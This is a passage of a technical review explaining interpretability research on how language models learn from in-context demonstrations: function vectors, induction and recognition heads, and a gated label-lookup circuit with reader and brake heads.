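$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^t$$

5. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without demonstrations, about a third of the way through the layers.

In step 2, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.15.

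Across six tasks, GPT-J without demonstrations got 5.5% of answers right, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the demonstrations' effect the vector reproduces. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completes "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the vector for capitals added, it writes "you think of Amsterdam".

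This is strong evidence that demonstrations can identify a task and let the model use knowledge it already has. The vector is an average over many countries, so it can't contain the capital of the country in the question. Yet GPT-J named the correct capital in 83.2% of cases, so the link between each country and its capital must have come from the weights.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether the vector merely narrows the possible answers. Under the logit lens, the vector for capitals gives tokens such as "Moscow" and "Paris", and the one for plurals gives plural nouns. They built new vectors that favoured the same top 100 tokens in the same proportions. Accuracy fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the new one for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals. A list of likely answers therefore helps a lot with capitals but hardly at all with antonyms, where the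 right answer depends on the meaning of the word. Comparatives are probably closer to antonyms, since nearly every adjective has a different answer.

The vector also needs later components to act on it. Adding it in late layers had much less effect in Todd and colleagues' tests. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this dependence in Gemma 2 2B, using patterns of the form ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without demonstrations, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With nine later retrieval heads removed, the same vector raised it to only 13%. The answer to such a pattern is in the prompt, so these heads may differ from those that recall facts, but factual recall could similarly rely on later heads to retrieve the answer once the vector has specified the task.

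A single example can supply part of a function vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, calculated a vector for each example in a prompt by stopping the last token from attending to the other examples. A weighted sum of these vectors came close to the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. When some examples fitted more than one task, the heads attended more to those that fitted only one. "Small is smaller" is slightly ambiguous because it fits both "give the comparative" and "add -er". Adding the example "good is better" would rule out the second.

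### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

The heads that produce function vectors mostly attend to the answers in the demonstrations, as induction heads often do. The attention pattern Yao and colleagues observed therefore can't show which kind of head they found.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 Medium. They scored each head for induction on a random sequence of 50 tokens that appears twice. At each token in the second appearance, the score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the token that followed it the first time. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' measure of how much a head's average output restores the correct answer.

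In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both measures. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. But heads that scored high on one measure usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so removing induction heads could do damage just because some of them also contribute to function vectors. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads except those in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. They removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations.

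With this control, removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, function-vector heads and induction heads mattered about equally. GPT-2 Medium has about 350 million parameters, so induction heads could still matter for its comparatives. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also finds that function-vector heads matter more for tasks with a few examples. It reports that induction heads play a larger role in models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly.

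Earlier studies had given induction heads the main role partly because they used a different measure, the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In most of the models, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did. Repeated names and phrases in a long text are easy to copy, but a model cannot produce "taller" by copying from "small is smaller".

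In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, may help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

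Some heads that respond to the demonstrations work against the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found them in three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four labelled pairs of numbers. Removing these "cancellers" raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups left it unchanged. A group of heads with almost no net effect can therefore include heads with strong, opposing effects. The same could be true of the random heads in Yao and colleagues' control, so their small combined effect doesn't mean that each head was irrelevant.

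### Recognising the possible answers and choosing one

Learning from examples involves at least two steps. In a sentiment task, the model has to recognise that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" and choose the one that fits the new sentence. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads responsible for each step.

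Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, $Y$ the set of labels, $y^*$ the correct label, and $u_y$ the vector that the output matrix uses to score label $y$. The label vectors span a small subspace of the residual stream, and $P_Y$ projects a vector onto it. The task-recognition score measures how much of the head's output lies in that subspace:

$$\text{TR} = \lVert P_Y a \rVert$$

The task-learning score measures how strongly this part of the output favours the correct label over the others:

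$$\text{TL} = \frac{1}{\lVert P_Y a \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{|Y|-1} \sum_{y' \neq y^*} a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})$$

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the vector for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is correct. A head that outputs (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.24, but its learning score is 0 because it raises both labels equally. A head that outputs (1, −1, 4) has a lower recognition score of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, but its learning score is $2/\sqrt{2}$, also about 1.41, which is the highest possible with these labels.

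Both scores can be misleading. A head that outputs (−3, −3, 1) also gets a recognition score of 4.24, although it makes both labels less likely. The learning score does not measure the size of the contribution, so a head that outputs (0.01, −0.01, 4) scores as high as one that outputs (1, −1, 4). These limitations make it important to test what the selected heads do.

Yang and colleagues ran these tests on six models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B. They used seven classification datasets, each with eight demonstrations per prompt:

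| Datasets | Labels |
|---|---|
| SST-2, MR | positive, negative |
| SUBJ | subjective, objective |
| TREC | abbreviation, entity, description, human, location, number |
| SNLI, CB | true, maybe, false |
| RTE | true, false |

They removed the top 3% of heads on each score, about 30 heads in Llama 3 8B. They then measured accuracy and the share of answers that were permitted labels, whether right or wrong. Removing the recognition heads cut this share from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but the share of permitted labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a permitted label but chose the right one less often.

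Changing the demonstrations gave further evidence that the two groups of heads do different work. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts but kept the labels, removing the learning heads made almost no difference, because the examples no longer showed which texts went with which labels. Removing the recognition heads still severely hurt performance. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", removing the learning heads raised accuracy.

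In another test, the labels were digits, and removing the recognition heads had much less effect. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the change in labels. But in the Llama models, removing recognition heads they had found using the labels "positive" and "negative" also reduced accuracy to near zero on RTE, where the labels are "true" and "false". It isn't clear why the same heads matter much more for one new set of labels than for the other. For labels without a useful meaning, the models may rely on a different mechanism, which the next section describes.

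Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, while learning heads attend more to the new question. Surprisingly, the learning heads tend to be in earlier layers. Under the logit lens, the correct label scores higher than the wrong labels after only a few layers, but the labels don't overtake unrelated words until much later. The model can therefore rank "positive" above "negative" while both are still unlikely answers.

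Induction heads behave mostly like recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning, and removing them had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. Part of this overlap comes from how Yang and colleagues defined induction heads. They scored heads by their attention from the last token to the labels in the demonstrations, which is also where recognition heads get their information. Yin and Steinhardt used repeated random tokens, a stricter test of copying. Some of Yang and colleagues' induction heads would probably count as function-vector heads in the earlier study, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

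Adding the heads' outputs to prompts without demonstrations confirmed the division between the two kinds of head. On the classification tasks, outputs from recognition heads restored most of the accuracy that demonstrations provide, and outputs from learning heads usually restored less. Learning heads did better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which takes more than recognising a short list of labels.

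### What the demonstration adds to stored knowledge

Examples in a prompt can show how reviews correspond to sentiment labels, but an example about France doesn't reveal the capital of Germany. One of Yang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to factual recall. In prompts such as "France, big → Paris, small", the model has to name a capital and then an antonym. Removing the learning heads for one task had little effect on the other task, but removing the recognition heads for either task harmed both, even though the tasks have no answers in common.

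For capitals, a learning head favours "Berlin" over other capitals when the question is about Germany. The name "task learning" is misleading here, since the demonstrations don't contain this fact. Such a head attends to the question and helps select a stored answer, much like the mover heads in a knowledge circuit. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the learning heads and mover heads are the same. If they are, demonstrations may leave most of the recall route unchanged and mainly add heads that specify the kind of answer.

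The scores for comparatives fit this interpretation fairly well. The new heads read the demonstration, so they are more likely to supply the task or the type of answer than the comparative of a particular adjective. Heads that read "tall" could already be in the circuit without the demonstration, in which case Yao and colleagues would not have counted them as new. The question itself also contains the words "comparative form", so some information about the task should remain when the new heads are removed. This could be why the score falls by only about half.

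The evidence for recognition heads comes from models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, so GPT-2 Medium may work differently. Examining its wrong answers after removing the new heads would test this directly. If it completes "The comparative form of tall is" with "a" or "the", those heads were signalling what kind of word to give. If it answers "smaller" or "larger", it still recognises the task, and the new heads were helping it find the comparative of "tall".

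## Learning made-up labels from the prompt

The word "taller" is already in GPT-2 Medium's vocabulary and training data, so a demonstration about "small" may only help the model find it. With invented labels, the model can't have learned in training what each label stands for. Suppose a prompt has a dozen lines, each with a short sentence, an arrow and a label. "A gorgeous evening with old friends" is labeled "foo", and a complaint about cold soup is labeled "bar". The last line reads "I would not go back to that place" and stops at the arrow. A model that reliably answers "bar" must have learned from the prompt that "bar" marks unpleasant sentences.

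The model still needs stored knowledge to recognise an unpleasant sentence, and only has to learn from the prompt which label goes with which class. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) isolated this step by replacing meaningful labels with invented ones, "foo" and "bar", and found that the change hurt small models much more than large ones. On a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM did better than chance only at 540 billion parameters.

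Much smaller models can learn simpler pairings. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B do this.

### The lookup on one prompt

In Qwen, the process runs as follows:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty "writer" heads attend from each label back to its sentence. They write the sentence's class, such as pleasant or unpleasant, into the residual stream at the label.
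2. At the final arrow, other heads write the class of the new sentence. L22H10 and L23H26 do much of this work.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads compare that class with the class stored at each label. They attend most to the labels that match and copy them to the final arrow.
4. Later heads and MLPs turn the copied information into logits, while about two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label.

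A further signal, which depends on whether any label has appeared twice, opens the lookup in step 3.

Each label position therefore works like a row in a table, with the sentence's class as the key and the label as the value. Unlike ordinary induction heads, the readers match classes instead of tokens, so they can match two sentences that share no words.

Earlier work described parts of this process. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* divides it into encoding the texts, merging them with their labels, and retrieving the result. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found that Gemma-2 2B builds representations of the individual examples before combining them. Gao and Gao add tests of what each label position stores and which heads use it.

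### Exchanging labels and replacing sentences

Their main measure is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. It is in nats (natural-log units), so a margin of 2 means the correct label is about 7.4 times as probable as the other.

Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer. They then copied the keys and values at the label tokens, in every layer, from the swapped prompt into the run on the original prompt. In Qwen, this changed the margin by −7.18 nats, exactly as much as swapping the labels did.

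The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so copying everything that other positions can read from those tokens must reproduce the changed run exactly. This match would occur even in an untrained transformer, so it gives no evidence about how the model learns. Gao and Gao treat it only as a check on their software.

In a narrower patch, copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the change. For the eight readers with the sharpest attention, the values contributed −2.16 nats, while the keys moved the margin by 0.56 in the wrong direction. The readers therefore get the label's identity from the values.

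Next, Gao and Gao changed the class of one sentence but kept its label, so that "foo" might follow a complaint, for example. With six demonstrations, this moved Qwen's margin by −2.87 nats. For the same eight readers, the keys now contributed −0.55 nats, while the values moved the margin by 0.10 nats in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the sentence's class is in the keys.

As a control, they replaced a sentence with a different one of the same class and length. The margin changed by only +0.08 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the effect came from changing the sentence's class rather than from changing the sentence at all. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used such controls to test attention heads in three instruction-tuned models and found that some effects were either absent or too broad to show that a head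 carried a particular computation.

The effect has the same direction in all three models, but its size varies greatly. Changing a sentence's class moved the margin by only −0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama, possibly because the prompts differed. The Qwen figure is therefore a poor guide to how much one demonstration usually matters.

Gao and Gao measured the readers' share by changing a sentence's class in new prompts and copying only the outputs of twenty readers into the original run. With rare words such as "zorp" as labels, this reproduced −1.08 of Qwen's −1.80 nats, or 60%. With "foo" and "bar", it reproduced −0.54 of −0.95, or 57%. The share was about half in Llama and slightly over 100% in SmolLM3.

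When the labels were rare words, about a quarter of the effect that passed through Qwen's readers depended on attention heads in the last six layers, and 39% depended on the MLPs in those layers. The rest reached the logits directly.

### The softmax expression

Each reader divides its attention among all positions in the prompt. Some of it goes to the first position, which serves as an "attention sink": heads attend there when they have little else to read. In Gao and Gao's account, the share that goes to matching labels is:

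$$\text{share} = \frac{nw}{nw + (N-n) + s + r}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels in the prompt, and $n$ is the number whose class matches the new sentence. A position's weight is $e$ raised to its attention score, scaled so that a non-matching label has weight 1. A matching label has weight $w$, the sink has weight $s$, and all other positions have a combined weight of $r$.

Suppose there are twelve labels, six of which match, and each matching label has a weight of 10 while each non-matching label has a weight of 1. If the sink and all other positions have a combined weight of 20, the matching labels receive 60/(60 + 6 + 20), or about 70% of the attention. If only two labels match, they receive 20/(20 + 10 + 20), or 40%.

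The expression follows from the definition of softmax, but whether the same constants describe a head on different prompts has to be tested. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with two to six matching labels. The fitted expression came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. That margin is lenient for many heads, some of which give matching labels only a few hundredths of their attention. A head with a true share of 0.03 would pass even if the expression predicted 0.12.

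The same constants also predicted prompts with one matching label fairly well, with median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. They failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where Gao and Gao had required a median error below 0.07 but found 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. The predicted share was almost always too high. L29H11, for example, gave matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are. The expression doesn't explain this limit, so it is safest to use it only for prompts of the length it was fitted on.

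### Opening the lookup

A model that copied a label after every arrow would often be wrong in ordinary text. Qwen chose the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. It could still retrieve a label that appeared only once if other labels in the prompt were repeated.

Gao and Gao found a direction in the residual stream at the final arrow that separates prompts with repeated labels from otherwise identical prompts without them. They call it the gate. In three strong readers, adding the gate to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to matching labels. Adding random directions of the same length changed this relative score by at most 0.2 nats.

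In the worked example, a closed gate might raise the sink's score by 3 nats, which multiplies its weight by about 20. If the sink accounted for the whole weight of 20, its weight would rise to about 400, and matching labels would receive 13% of the attention.

Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels and supply part of the gate signal. On prompts with repeated labels, removing them lowered the signal from 18.3 to −0.3 in one test but only from 18 to 13 in another, so the size of their contribution is uncertain. In SmolLM3, removing the corresponding heads raised the margin.

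The gate also does more than control the twenty readers. When Gao and Gao removed the gate's direction from those readers' queries, its effect on Qwen's answer fell by only a quarter to a third. They did not find what carries the rest of the effect. Llama's gate is much weaker, since Llama gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

Gao and Gao found a clue to why the gate exists by training a small transformer from scratch. When every prompt had a consistent pairing, the model learned the lookup but no gate. They then made the answer unpredictable whenever labels did not repeat, so that lookup was useful only after a repeat. A gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task. This is good evidence that a gate forms when using the examples is sometimes a mistake, although steering along the gate's direction worked only partly and varied between runs.

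### Pushing against the latest label

Removing Qwen's 24 brake heads raised the correct label's margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it. Removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by only 0.22. The brake heads therefore lower the margin, but they also correct a bias toward recent labels. The reader heads attend more to recent labels, and without the brake heads the model tends to predict whichever label came last.

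Recency causes errors in other tasks too. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) tested whether models could learn specific pairs from examples, such as a person and a sport. In 72.7% of the failures, the model copied a recent answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) found that the damage done by one false example depends on its position. When such an example made Qwen3-4B fail an arithmetic task, 81% of the wrong answers followed the false rule, even though most of the examples were correct.

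Gao and Gao expected further training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, because recency hurts performance on those prompts. The training did not strengthen them. Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats after this training, compared with 1.44 nats after training on prompts with few demonstrations.

### Why one strong reader isn't enough

Removing twenty readers lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02 nats. Removing the most important reader alone lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats. Kim likewise found no dominant head; the most important one accounted for 4.17% of the effect of the examples.

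Gao and Gao's explanation is that each head has limited output. If the largest direct contribution from any head is $\beta$, a margin $M$ produced by heads requires at least this many of them:

$$\left\lceil \frac{M}{\beta} \right\rceil$$

No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. A margin of 1.3 therefore needs at least 1.3/0.2 = 6.5, or seven heads.

This explains why one head can't produce the answer in the trained model, but seven is far fewer than ninety. The limit of 0.2 was also measured after training, so it can't explain why training produced weak heads. In the small transformer trained from scratch, one or two readers were enough for margins near 10 nats.

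Amplifying a few heads tests the explanation more directly. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels. Removing the other seventeen readers lowered it by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of the loss. Amplifying them eightfold made things worse. So the other readers must supply information that these three lack, as well as more output. Gao and Gao say it is still an open question why training spread the work this way.

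They also predicted that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions would lower a margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5. The result gave this only weak support, as the margin fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval for the change from −0.56 to +0.24.

### When labels have meanings

Real words add a second influence on the answer. If sentences about animals carry the label "food" and sentences about meals carry "animal", the demonstrations favour one label and the meanings of the words favour the other. Gao and Gao gave each model the same prompts with natural and exchanged labels. With $M_{\text{nat}}$ and $M_{\text{ex}}$ for the two margins, always counting the demonstrated label as correct, they split the answer into two parts:

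$$R = \frac{M_{\text{nat}} + M_{\text{ex}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{nat}} - M_{\text{ex}}}{2}$$

$R$ is the part that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows word meaning. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen3, in nats:

| Model | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
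| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two influences cancel when the labels are exchanged. Both grow with size, but $R$ grows faster, so larger models increasingly follow the demonstrations. The readers, brakes and gate are all present here at 0.6 billion parameters, and their relative strength changes gradually, whereas the 2023 study described the ability to follow exchanged labels as emerging only in large models.

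The results in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) are also consistent with a near tie. After eight demonstrations with reversed sentiment labels, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B followed the reversed labels on 52 to 53% of reviews.

For $R$, the circuit explains the answer well, but only after Gao and Gao enlarged it. The original heads preserved a quarter to a half of $R$. Gao and Gao then searched for other heads that mattered with real words and added 110 in Qwen, for a total of 189. Keeping only these heads at the final arrow, along with the MLPs, lowered $R$ by 0.16 of its 2.87 nats, while keeping a random set of the same size instead lowered it by 2.89.

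The enlarged circuit is less faithful with invented labels. On prompts with "foo" and "bar", the margin for the right label was 1.44 nats with the circuit alone, compared with 0.55 in the full model. The circuit's margin is larger because many of the heads it leaves out reduce the margin. The test also replaced heads only at the final arrow and left the earlier writing of classes intact.

Gao and Gao conclude that the part that follows word meaning lies outside the circuit. As evidence, they report that removing all but a few late MLPs lowers the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with invented ones. If those figures are for Qwen3-4B, whose margins on these prompts were 5.40 and 1.62, the loss is about 70% in both cases and isn't evidence that these MLPs matter specifically for word meaning. The brakes also act on $P$, so the circuit influences how much word meaning affects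 the answer, even if that meaning enters elsewhere.

The split assumes that the demonstrations are equally strong with natural and exchanged labels. If the lookup works better when the labels make sense, some of its contribution will appear in $P$.

### Using stored knowledge to learn something new

The claim that demonstrations activate stored knowledge can explain how a model names capitals, because a function vector can trigger recall of a city already stored in the model. It can't fully explain how a model learns to label pleasant sentences "foo", because that pairing exists only in the prompt.

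But the model can learn a pairing only for classes it already represents. Gao and Gao tried classes based on whether a word had an odd or even number of letters, on its third letter, and on rules about digits. None was linearly readable at the arrow, and the models did not learn to label them however many demonstrations they saw. When the researchers wrote a class signal into the matching labels and the final arrow by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the later stages could use the class once it was supplied.

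The procedure for learning the pairing also comes from training. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, found that a circuit for applying abstract rules to arbitrary tokens is active well before a model becomes accurate. The causal contribution of individual heads grew as much as eightfold as the number of examples rose from one to ten. In this sense, the examples do activate a stored, general procedure for using new pairings.

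Demonstrations can also override knowledge that the model has already retrieved. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight descriptions, all labelled "cat", and then described a dog. Accuracy was at most 12% in six models. In Llama-3.2-1B, "dog" almost always scored higher than "cat" under the logit lens in the middle layers, but the later layers reversed this. When Liu used five different nonsense labels, the models gave those labels 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%, as we would expect from a lookup that copies labels from the prompt.

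The foo/bar account covers a narrow task: two classes, short sentences, single-token labels and at most twelve demonstrations. Gao and Gao did not test long instructions or pairings among many classes. They found that the base model's heads still perform the lookup after instruction tuning. They had expected tuning to strengthen only the influence of word meaning, but $R$ and $P$ both grew by a factor of about 2.5.

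### Learning a rule or recognising a known one

Small transformers can develop separate mechanisms for learning from the prompt and for retrieving what they learned in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied this in two-layer models, using a task from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). Each training sequence comes from one of $K$ Markov chains, each a table of the probabilities that any of ten symbols follows another.

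A model can predict the next symbol by finding earlier occurrences of the current one and counting what followed them. An induction head does this, and the method works even when the sequence comes from a transition table the model has never seen. The model can instead identify which training table produced the sequence and use the probabilities stored in its weights. This second method needs less of the sequence but fails on new tables.

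For the second strategy, the model turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda$ and averages these vectors:

$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda(s_0,s_1) + \lambda(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1},s_n)}{n}$$

Here $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the symbols seen so far. The result, $\varphi$, is a task vector that identifies the table. The last MLP combines it with the current symbol to make a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues copied a task vector from one sequence into another, the model used the first sequence's table. This is strong evidence that the vector selects the stored probabilities.

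The number of training tables determines which mechanism develops. With fewer than about 94 tables, the models memorised them. With between about 94 and 7,000, they first learned to count, then switched to memorisation if trained for long enough. With more than about 7,000, they kept counting. The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation raised it tenfold. The upper threshold is less certain because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how long the switch took.

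The foo/bar lookup is closer to the induction head because it gets the pairing from the prompt, while retrieving a known capital is closer to recognising a stored table. The results with real-word labels suggest that a pretrained model can use both on the same prompt. In a simplified model without an induction head, Gibson and colleagues found that task vectors, besides identifying stored tables, could carry the statistics of new ones if the vectors were large enough and the training data varied enough. So finding a function vector in a large model doesn't show whether the model recognised a familiar task or learned a new one from the examples.
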